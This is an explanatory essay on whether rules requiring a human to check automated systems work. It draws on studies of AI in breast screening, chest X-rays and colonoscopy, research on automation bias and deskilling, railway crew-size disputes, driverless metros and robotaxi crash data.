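These two studies give the strongest evidence against requiring a radiologist to read every mammogram. Radiologists still read the suspicious scans in both studies, so the results support using the program to sort scans rather than leaving all of them to it.

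Even a review that finds extra cancers may not be worth its cost. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 British women invited to screening at age 50. Using two human readers plus AI produced the greatest health benefit, but it cost more than the National Health Service usually accepts for such a gain. Replacing both readers with AI was the most cost-effective option and would save about £26 million a year, a modest share of the screening programme's cost of almost £200 million. That estimate depends on the AI being as accurate in routine use as in research.

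### What radiologists dismiss

Human review is more useful when a program flags too much. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres and replaced the second of two human readers with a Google program. They then had pairs of readers settle the cases that would normally go to arbitration. Google helped run the study.

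The program wrongly flagged 3,124 healthy women among those cases, and the readers correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The readers therefore prevented about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed.

The value of that trade-off depends on the cancers. The original screening had found only 13 of the 93. Another 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at that screening, three years later. Either the program or the first reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that appeared between screenings, but only 9 percent remained flagged after arbitration. The readers thus dismissed most of the flags that could have led to earlier diagnosis of these cancers.

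The readers had some excuse for dismissing these cancers, because they were looking for a few hundred among more than 8,000 disputed cases. In 36 of the 84 dismissed cancers whose location the researchers knew, the program had marked the wrong place, so a recall might not have found the tumour. The readers could also see a woman's earlier mammograms, which the program did not use. If a shadow had not changed in three years, they had a reason to ignore it, although that was the wrong decision in these cases.

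In breast screening, humans and machines miss some different cancers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the same Google program on mammograms from 115,973 women and compared it with the first human reader. The program alone flagged 54 percent of the cancers that came to light within 39 months, compared with the reader's 44 percent, but it raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader with the program. The human and the program together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two had found.

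### Too little trust, or too much?

Radiologists could benefit from these differences if they knew when to believe the program. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray with or without a program's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored the radiologists against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

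The program was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Giving them the patient's clinical history did improve it, which suggests that physicians have useful information that a program lacks. The researchers calculated that someone who perfectly combined the radiologist's judgement with the program's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists.

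Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how radiologists used the predictions. They gave the program too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. The program then flags the X-ray, and it flags patients with the disease four times as often as patients without it. If the flag were independent evidence, the odds would rise to

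1/4 × 4 = 1,

or a 50 percent chance. But if the program is reacting to the same shadow, its flag adds little and the chance is still close to 20 percent.

Radiologists who give the program's predictions too little weight still get some benefit from them, but counting the same evidence twice can make them less accurate than they would be without the predictions. In the experiment, predictions improved accuracy when the program gave a condition a very low probability and reduced it when the probability was in the middle range. The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine AI predictions with their own judgment better.

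Their program dates from 2019, so the comparison with radiologists is partly out of date. A better program would make AI alone more accurate, but would not by itself stop radiologists from counting evidence twice. The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report a fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest.

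An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

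The experiment shows that experience only partly protects against automation bias. The danger in screening is probably smaller than the results suggest, because a wrong category on the scale does not always mean a missed cancer. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller 2025 experiment, with nine readers, in which false AI marks on brain scans misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones.

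Physicians can trust a program too little on average and still follow some of its bad advice. Radiologists in both the chest X-ray and the mammogram experiments had trouble telling the program's good advice from its bad, and a review can't improve a diagnosis unless the reviewer can tell the two apart.

Trust also changes with use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots and others almost none, so whether a finding was accepted depended heavily on who reviewed it. Patient deaths did not change. The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned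 that the program was usually right or that they had stopped checking as carefully, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

### Physicians and language models

Physicians can also ask a language model for a diagnosis from a written description of the case. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of this kind of open-ended reasoning. On written cases, GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 92 percent alone, physicians with access to it scored 76 percent, and physicians without it scored 74 percent. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be chance.

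That trial included the comparison that most screening trials omit, and the physicians made the model's answers worse. But the cases were written summaries, so someone had already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. Physicians might add more at that stage than they do when checking the final answer. The physicians in the trial also had no set procedure for using the model, and some may have asked it poor questions or ignored its replies.

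Training does not fully solve the problem. Sánchez describes another trial in which incorrect advice from a language model misled physicians who had been trained to use AI critically.

Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, and their errors are likely to be rarer and less obvious. An average physician would therefore probably find it harder to improve on their answers. But greater capability does not show how well these models perform with real patients, whose accounts can be incomplete or misleading.

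### When average accuracy is not the point

A program may beat physicians on average and still need their review where it has not been tested well, such as on new scanners. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the Google program flagged 6.3 percent of women scanned on an older machine and 10.9 percent of those scanned on a newer one from the same manufacturer. When the researchers ran it at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect patients' care, it initially flagged 11 to 12 percent of women, while the first human readers flagged 4 to 5 percent. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016. Radiologists reviewing the flagged scans could have dismissed many of the false alarms, but doing so would have taken much extra work.

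Patients can also differ from those in the test data. The program recalled fewer women than human readers did at a first screening, but more at later screenings, where the readers could compare new images with old ones. It also could not process every scan. Warren and colleagues had to leave out almost 9 percent of women, including those with breast implants, whose mammograms would still need two human readers.

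A program's accuracy on rare diseases is hard to measure because there are few cases to test it on. If a program has found all 50 cases of a rare tumour in its test data, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6 percent, by the rule of three. A program may also not look for some conditions at all. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the software gave predictions for only two of the eight main categories of abnormality on the radiologists' form. A radiologist who checks only those two predictions will miss the abnormalities the program doesn't look for, so the review helps with those only if it is a full reading.

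Even extensive testing may not predict how well a program will work in a new hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled a decade of studies and put the accuracy of AI alone at about 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in a new screening programme, its accuracy could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.96. A program that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored 0.63 when independent researchers tested it.

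These are good reasons to have physicians read all scans when a hospital first introduces a program or changes its equipment, but weaker reasons to do so indefinitely. The London researchers noticed the excess recalls after about two weeks by comparing overall recall rates. But if a new scanner had made the program miss more cancers, the recall rate might have looked normal. So someone would still have to recheck some of the cleared scans, preferably without seeing the program's result.

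## What happens when the human stays but has little to do?

As a machine improves, the person who checks it finds fewer mistakes. A rule may still require that person's approval, but this can become nominal oversight, in which someone is formally responsible without the time, information, skill or authority to change the result. This can happen without anyone intending it, just because engineers have automated most of a job well.

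### The job that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem using industrial plants and cockpits. She began with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is usually watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

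Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at the moment of takeover. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone responding to a sudden alarm does not have that time. A takeover usually means something unusual has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

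Bainbridge also noticed that the damage could be delayed. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand and still relied on what they had learned. Their successors would never have that experience. A good safety record in the early years of automation may therefore be weak evidence of how well the next generation will cope.

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth gives the example of Air France Flight 447. In 2009 its autopilot cut out over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. Hallsworth blames the crash on skills the pilots had not used for years, though faulty airspeed readings had also confused them.

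Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them regular practice in a simulator. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. That is awkward for an employer who automated to save money, because training will seem least necessary where the machine rarely fails.

### Waiting for a rare mistake

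People are bad at watching machines as well as at taking over from them. In a series of experiments, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, though they still caught most of them. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's work, therefore overstated the problem in calling it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults. But serious faults in a good automated system are far rarer than those jumps were.

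When operators have little to do, engineers usually add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers may also make operators write down readings regularly. Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without taking them in. People can also sign a form without taking in what it says.

As a machine gets more accurate, each error a human checker catches also costs more in wages. Suppose checking one result takes a minute. If the machine is wrong once in 100 results, the checker meets an error about every 100 minutes. If it is wrong once in 10,000, the checker meets one about every 167 hours, or once a month in a full-time job. Even a checker who never missed an error would cost 100 times as much in wages for each one caught, and few people would stay that alert for a month.

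Automation bias makes matters worse, and it affects recruiters as well as radiologists reading mammograms. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Bainbridge advised against making a machine fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

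Some overseers have too much to do. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. The survey cannot show that the oversight caused the fatigue. Overloaded reviewers may approve the same mistakes that bored ones do.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors who had become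 used to AI performed without it.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. One possible reason is that the doctors had begun to wait for the software's marks. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had such help.

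But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate as before.

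A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages cannot be directly compared with the Polish ones.

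| Patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else lowered detection during those months. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

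The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Any loss may therefore be temporary. But someone who has to step in when a machine fails will normally have been using it until then, so the Polish conditions are more relevant. Budzyń and two colleagues later described their study as meant to generate hypotheses, and confirming the effect would take a randomised trial.

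### When a person makes the machine worse

Even a skilled and attentive person may not improve a machine's decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together. To combine such different tasks, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

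g = (average score of the combination − average score it is compared with) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second comparison slightly understates how well the combination did, because whichever did better alone in a given experiment may have been lucky. But it is the relevant comparison for an institution that is free to choose a person, a machine or both.

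The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. With the same set-up, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

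More than 95 percent of the systems studied left the final decision to a person, as a rule requiring human approval does. Such a rule should therefore work best where people still outperform the machine, but those are not usually the cases where anyone proposes removing the human.

The experiments mostly used older AI that sorted things into categories, and many participants were students or people doing small paid tasks online. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that people were learning to work with AI. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. In the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35).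 AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some errors probably remain.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it could not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. People and AI can also give independent opinions that are then combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different errors. In both arrangements people contribute something new, which they often don't when they only approve a finished answer.

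### Who takes the blame?

A person with little influence over a machine can still be useful to the company that runs it, by taking the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Control had shifted to the machines, but blame still fell on the nearest human operator. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, an operator can become a moral crumple zone by accident or by design.

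An Observer column titled *Moral crumple zones*, after Elish's phrase, applied it to the safety driver of an Uber test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was on the loop. Her job was to watch the road and intervene if necessary, but she had been looking down at a phone.

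Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the crash. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, so nobody was there to notice that Vasquez had stopped watching.

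The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the main cause, but also criticised Uber for poor safety planning and for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish's idea fits this case only partly. Vasquez had some control, because a driver watching the road could probably have braked in time, and she chose to look at the phone. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague and the automatic brakes that might have made up for it. It seems unfair that only she faced criminal charges.

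### Can an oversight rule do harm?

An ineffective reviewer may be worse than none if the reviewer's presence keeps a bad system in use. Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

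A welfare office might buy an inaccurate program for detecting fraud. Critics might get the program withdrawn if it acted alone, but if an official has to approve each accusation, the office can reply that a person makes every decision, even if the official almost always agrees with the program. Michigan's human reviewers still let through many false accusations of fraud.

Nobody can observe what an agency would have done without an oversight rule, so it is hard to prove that the rule keeps a bad program in use. Some agencies would have used the program anyway, and then even a weak reviewer would be better than none. But Green's proposed remedy does not depend on settling this. He would make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

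A natural reply is that these faults come from bad oversight, and that better training, more time and more authority could fix them. Green's own comments give this some support. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that reviewers who decide whether to ban Gmail accounts are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. An employer could give these reviewers fewer cases.

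Training can help preserve skills. In a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors will practise some tasks less as AI takes them over, and think this is harmless if doctors put the freed attention to better use. They want hospitals to schedule periods of work with the AI switched off, and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. Bainbridge similarly advised letting operators run the plant by hand. However, patients examined while the AI is off go without any benefit it might bring.

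Giving reviewers more time or authority is a less certain remedy. Extra time helps a rushed reviewer, but a bored one may not pay closer attention. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, people already had full authority to overrule the AI, and where the AI was better than they were, their involvement made the results worse than the AI's alone. More authority helps only someone who can tell when the AI is wrong. So the reply works well only for tasks that people can still do better than the AI at least some of the time.

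### Keeping the job but losing the work

A rule that requires a human signature can protect an occupation's jobs while damaging its members' professional identity. The fourth crew member on early jets had full pay and nothing meaningful to do, an arrangement that probably suited the pilots' union better than it suited anyone proud of flying. Bainbridge saw something similar in automated plants, where workers whose job had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justified. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators had their jobs either way, so they were defending the work itself.

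Hallsworth expects this conflict to be sharper for professionals, because AI takes over their judgement as well as their manual tasks. A weaver whose work at the loom was taken over by a machine could still judge the cloth. A radiologist who signs a program's reports may feel that the program now does the judging, and might even reject good answers out of boredom or resentment. That last idea is speculation, but if it is right, a rule that keeps the expert in place could make the results worse.

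The cancer specialists Ehsan and colleagues studied had the same worry about their treatment-planning software. One admitted accepting a suggestion despite having "no idea why the AI suggested it". Another wanted people to be "drivers of the 'loop'", not merely in it. The researchers responded by adding a feature that showed which colleagues had changed a plan, when and why, so the specialists could reason about more than the program's answer.

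Identity can also adapt to the new work. Hallsworth met software engineers who saw supervising AI agents as a promotion into management, while others wondered whether people who used AI were still real coders. Both groups still had jobs, so concern about employment alone does not explain the difference.

An employer could learn which motive matters more by offering professionals a choice between continuing to sign every case and taking full charge of a smaller number of difficult ones, with the same number of jobs and the same pay either way. People who cared mainly about their craft should prefer the second option. A union might still prefer the first, because the employer will find it easier to cut jobs once the machine handles the other cases alone.

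## What happened in other trades when the required human was removed?

Railways, taxi companies and hospitals have tried to operate without a person required by a law, a contract or a regulator. Some of these cases offer better evidence than aviation does, because road crashes that injure someone are common enough to count. In others, the person was removed before anyone had good evidence for or against removing them.

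### Firemen on locomotives without fires

A steam locomotive needed a fireman to feed the fire and keep water in the boiler while the engineer drove. A diesel has no fire, but in 1937 the firemen's union won a national agreement that kept a fireman on most American diesels. Railways owned few diesels at the time, so the agreement cost them little. By the late 1950s, diesels had replaced nearly all steam locomotives, and railways were paying for tens of thousands of firemen on diesels.

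The union argued that a fireman watched for signals and obstacles on the engineer's blind side, looked after the engines and could take over if the engineer collapsed. Pilots make much the same case for keeping a second pilot. But many locomotives had a pedal that applied the brakes if the engineer released it, whereas an airliner has to keep flying until someone or something lands it.

In 1959 the railways set out to remove firemen from freight and yard diesels. A presidential commission sided with the railways in 1962, the unions prepared to strike, and in 1963 Congress imposed arbitration, which it had never done in a peacetime labour dispute. The arbitrators let the railways abolish about 90 percent of these jobs but protected firemen with long service. The two sides settled in 1972, agreeing that the remaining firemen would retire or become engineers and that new firemen would be trainees.

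State "full-crew" laws also protected train crews. Arkansas required six people on many freight trains: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. It exempted railways with short lines, although their trains were not obviously safer. When the railways challenged the Arkansas laws in 1968, the US Supreme Court found the safety evidence conflicting and largely inconclusive, and left the decision to the state's legislators. Voters had earlier sided with the railways, repealing similar laws in California in 1964 and Washington in 1966.

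Nobody established how many accidents locomotive firemen prevented. Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). Train accidents fell sharply after 1980, but railways were also repairing neglected track, so the fall does not show that smaller crews did no harm.

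### Two people on a freight train

The remaining two are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train and deals with problems outside the cab. In July 2013 a parked oil train with a one-person crew rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. The engineer had not set enough hand brakes before leaving the train for the night. Canadian investigators could not determine whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

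The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety in the United States, proposed a minimum crew of two for trains in 2016. It dropped the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and it tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. An appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because the lack of data could not justify a national policy in favour of one-person crews either.

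The Federal Railroad Administration then reversed itself. Its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) makes two people the default. Smaller railways may keep the one-person crews they already use, and may start new ones if the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railways must first show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. The second pilot remains in the cockpit because of the same burden of proof.

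The regulator cited the length of some freight trains, now nearly three miles, and a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. But the largest railways use at least two people on all their main lines, so much of that increase probably happened on trains that already met the rule. The increase may be a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about one-person crews.

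Testimony from railway workers was more relevant. A former engineer described a young child on the track who did not respond to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child to move. Other witnesses explained how a conductor can help open a road crossing when a stopped train blocks an ambulance. These accounts show that a conductor can do things an engineer alone could not, but they do not show how often this saves a life.

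Both sides had obvious interests. The railways' trade associations challenged the rule, and the largest railway union joined the case to defend it. More than 98.5 percent of some 13,500 public comments supported the rule, though this may mainly show how well its supporters organised. Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews* reports that the transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, appealed to "common sense", while the railways replied that nobody had connected crew size to safety. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have been operating safely, but poor data also weaken that claim.

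On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. Quoting an earlier ruling, the majority said an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, objected that the regulator had cited no accident caused by having one person instead of two. She also criticised its estimate that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate left out wages because the largest railways already had two-person crews.

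That estimate creates a problem for the regulator. If no large railway would otherwise switch to one-person crews, the rule costs them little in wages but also prevents few accidents. If some would switch, the rule may save lives, but it also adds a real wage cost. The regulator could fairly say it did not know which railways would switch or when, but then it should have given a range.

The rule's history followed party politics more closely than new evidence. The regulator proposed a minimum under Barack Obama, abandoned it under Donald Trump and adopted it under Joe Biden. The judges divided along the same lines, with two Democratic appointees in the majority and Branch, a Trump appointee, on the other side.

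### Metros without drivers

The French city of Lille opened a metro with no drivers in 1983, and Paris finished converting its busiest line, Line 1, to driverless trains by the end of 2012. Computers track all the trains and keep them a safe distance apart. People are on the loop for driving, since control room staff watch the trains and can intervene. Other employees help passengers at stations.

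Engineers could remove the driver from a train without building a machine that did everything a driver did. Many driverless lines have glass doors along the platform edge that open only when a train has stopped, so nobody has to watch for passengers on the track. Nuremberg instead uses sensors to detect people on the track. A freight train in open country has no such protection at road crossings. Even so, the mining company Rio Tinto runs very long ore trains with nobody aboard through a remote part of Australia.

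Platform doors save lives whether or not the train has a driver. Chung and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the doors had reduced suicides at Seoul's metro stations by about 89 percent, and most of those trains had drivers. It would therefore be misleading to compare a new driverless line that has doors with an old line that doesn't and credit the difference in deaths to automation. A fair comparison would need two lines with the same doors and signals.

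Driverless metros do have accidents. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept a train's motors from receiving the command to change direction, and the train ran backwards into a buffer, injuring 14 people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a collision between two trains on a normally driverless line injured more than 200 people. One of the trains was empty, and an employee was driving it by hand after a fault, the kind of unusual situation in which Bainbridge expected people would have to take over.

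The Paris operator negotiated with its unions and moved Line 1's drivers to other lines or jobs, so the drivers lost less than they would have in a layoff. Many older lines still have drivers because new signals, trains and platform doors would be expensive.

### How safe is a car without a driver?

Robotaxis have produced the best safety data of any case here. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same counties, leaving out motorways and weighting the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most.

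Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside comparison is useful. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Eric Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the description of each driverless crash and counted the ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
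| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any with a reported injury | Any worth reporting to police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three compared with the 58 human drivers would have had. It does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, its 271 million miles would have led to only about three deaths. As with airliners, deaths are too rare to show a difference, but injuries are common enough.

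The results depend on some debatable choices. Because people do not report every crash, Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. The two comparisons cover different crashes and years, but the gap is still large. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance.

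A robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal crash reports from all US operators and found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 66 percent of crashes involving human drivers and 28 percent of those involving driverless cars, but the driverless figure was 44 percent when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag went off fell by 82 percent too. The airbag figure is a good answer because airbags don't depend on whether anyone is in the seat.

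Jang also found that operators' crash descriptions often omitted facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. For example, among crashes where the report named a police agency, a language model given only the descriptions classified 46 percent as not needing a call to the police. The IIHS researchers relied on such descriptions, so they may have missed some crashes. But even if they missed half of Waymo's crashes, its rate would still be 37 percent below the human rate.

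These figures cover mild climates and, in both studies, only ordinary streets. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive taxi driver. It also leaves out problems other than crashes. Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in 2025, and in July 2026 a congressman introduced a bill to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

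### Putting a driver back in the car

Some city councillors want to require a person in every robotaxi. Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reported that a proposal in Boston would require a "human safety operator" who could intervene, and would ban driverless cars until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers' jobs. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that four unions would have seats on the committee advising the mayor on whether to allow the cars at all. Those unions would have an interest in protecting jobs.

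Four Minneapolis councillors proposed a similar rule in September 2026. It would require a licensed driver, earning at least the minimum wage, to sit within reach of the controls. A Waymo manager called this a "de facto ban" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). That fairly describes the effect on the business, since robotaxi companies save money mainly by not paying drivers. The mayor did not endorse the proposal.

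The Teamsters, a union representing many truck and delivery drivers, have led much of the campaign and openly combine arguments about safety and jobs. A Teamsters press release (2025) quotes a local president who called driverless vehicles a threat to public safety and to professional drivers' livelihoods. GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025) reports that another official told a Boston rally that ride-share jobs were "under attack by Waymo". The union also supported California bills that would have required a person in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. In August 2026 its California branch went to court to try to stop the technology, according to a critical article, the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026).

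Claims Journal (2025) quoted Waymo's spokesman as saying that Boston would be banning its cars "based entirely on vibes". The crash data count against the claim that driverless cars are more dangerous than ordinary traffic. But they don't settle whether a safety operator would make a Waymo car safer still, because they compare driverless cars with human drivers. Researchers would have to compare Waymo cars with and without an operator on the same streets to find out.

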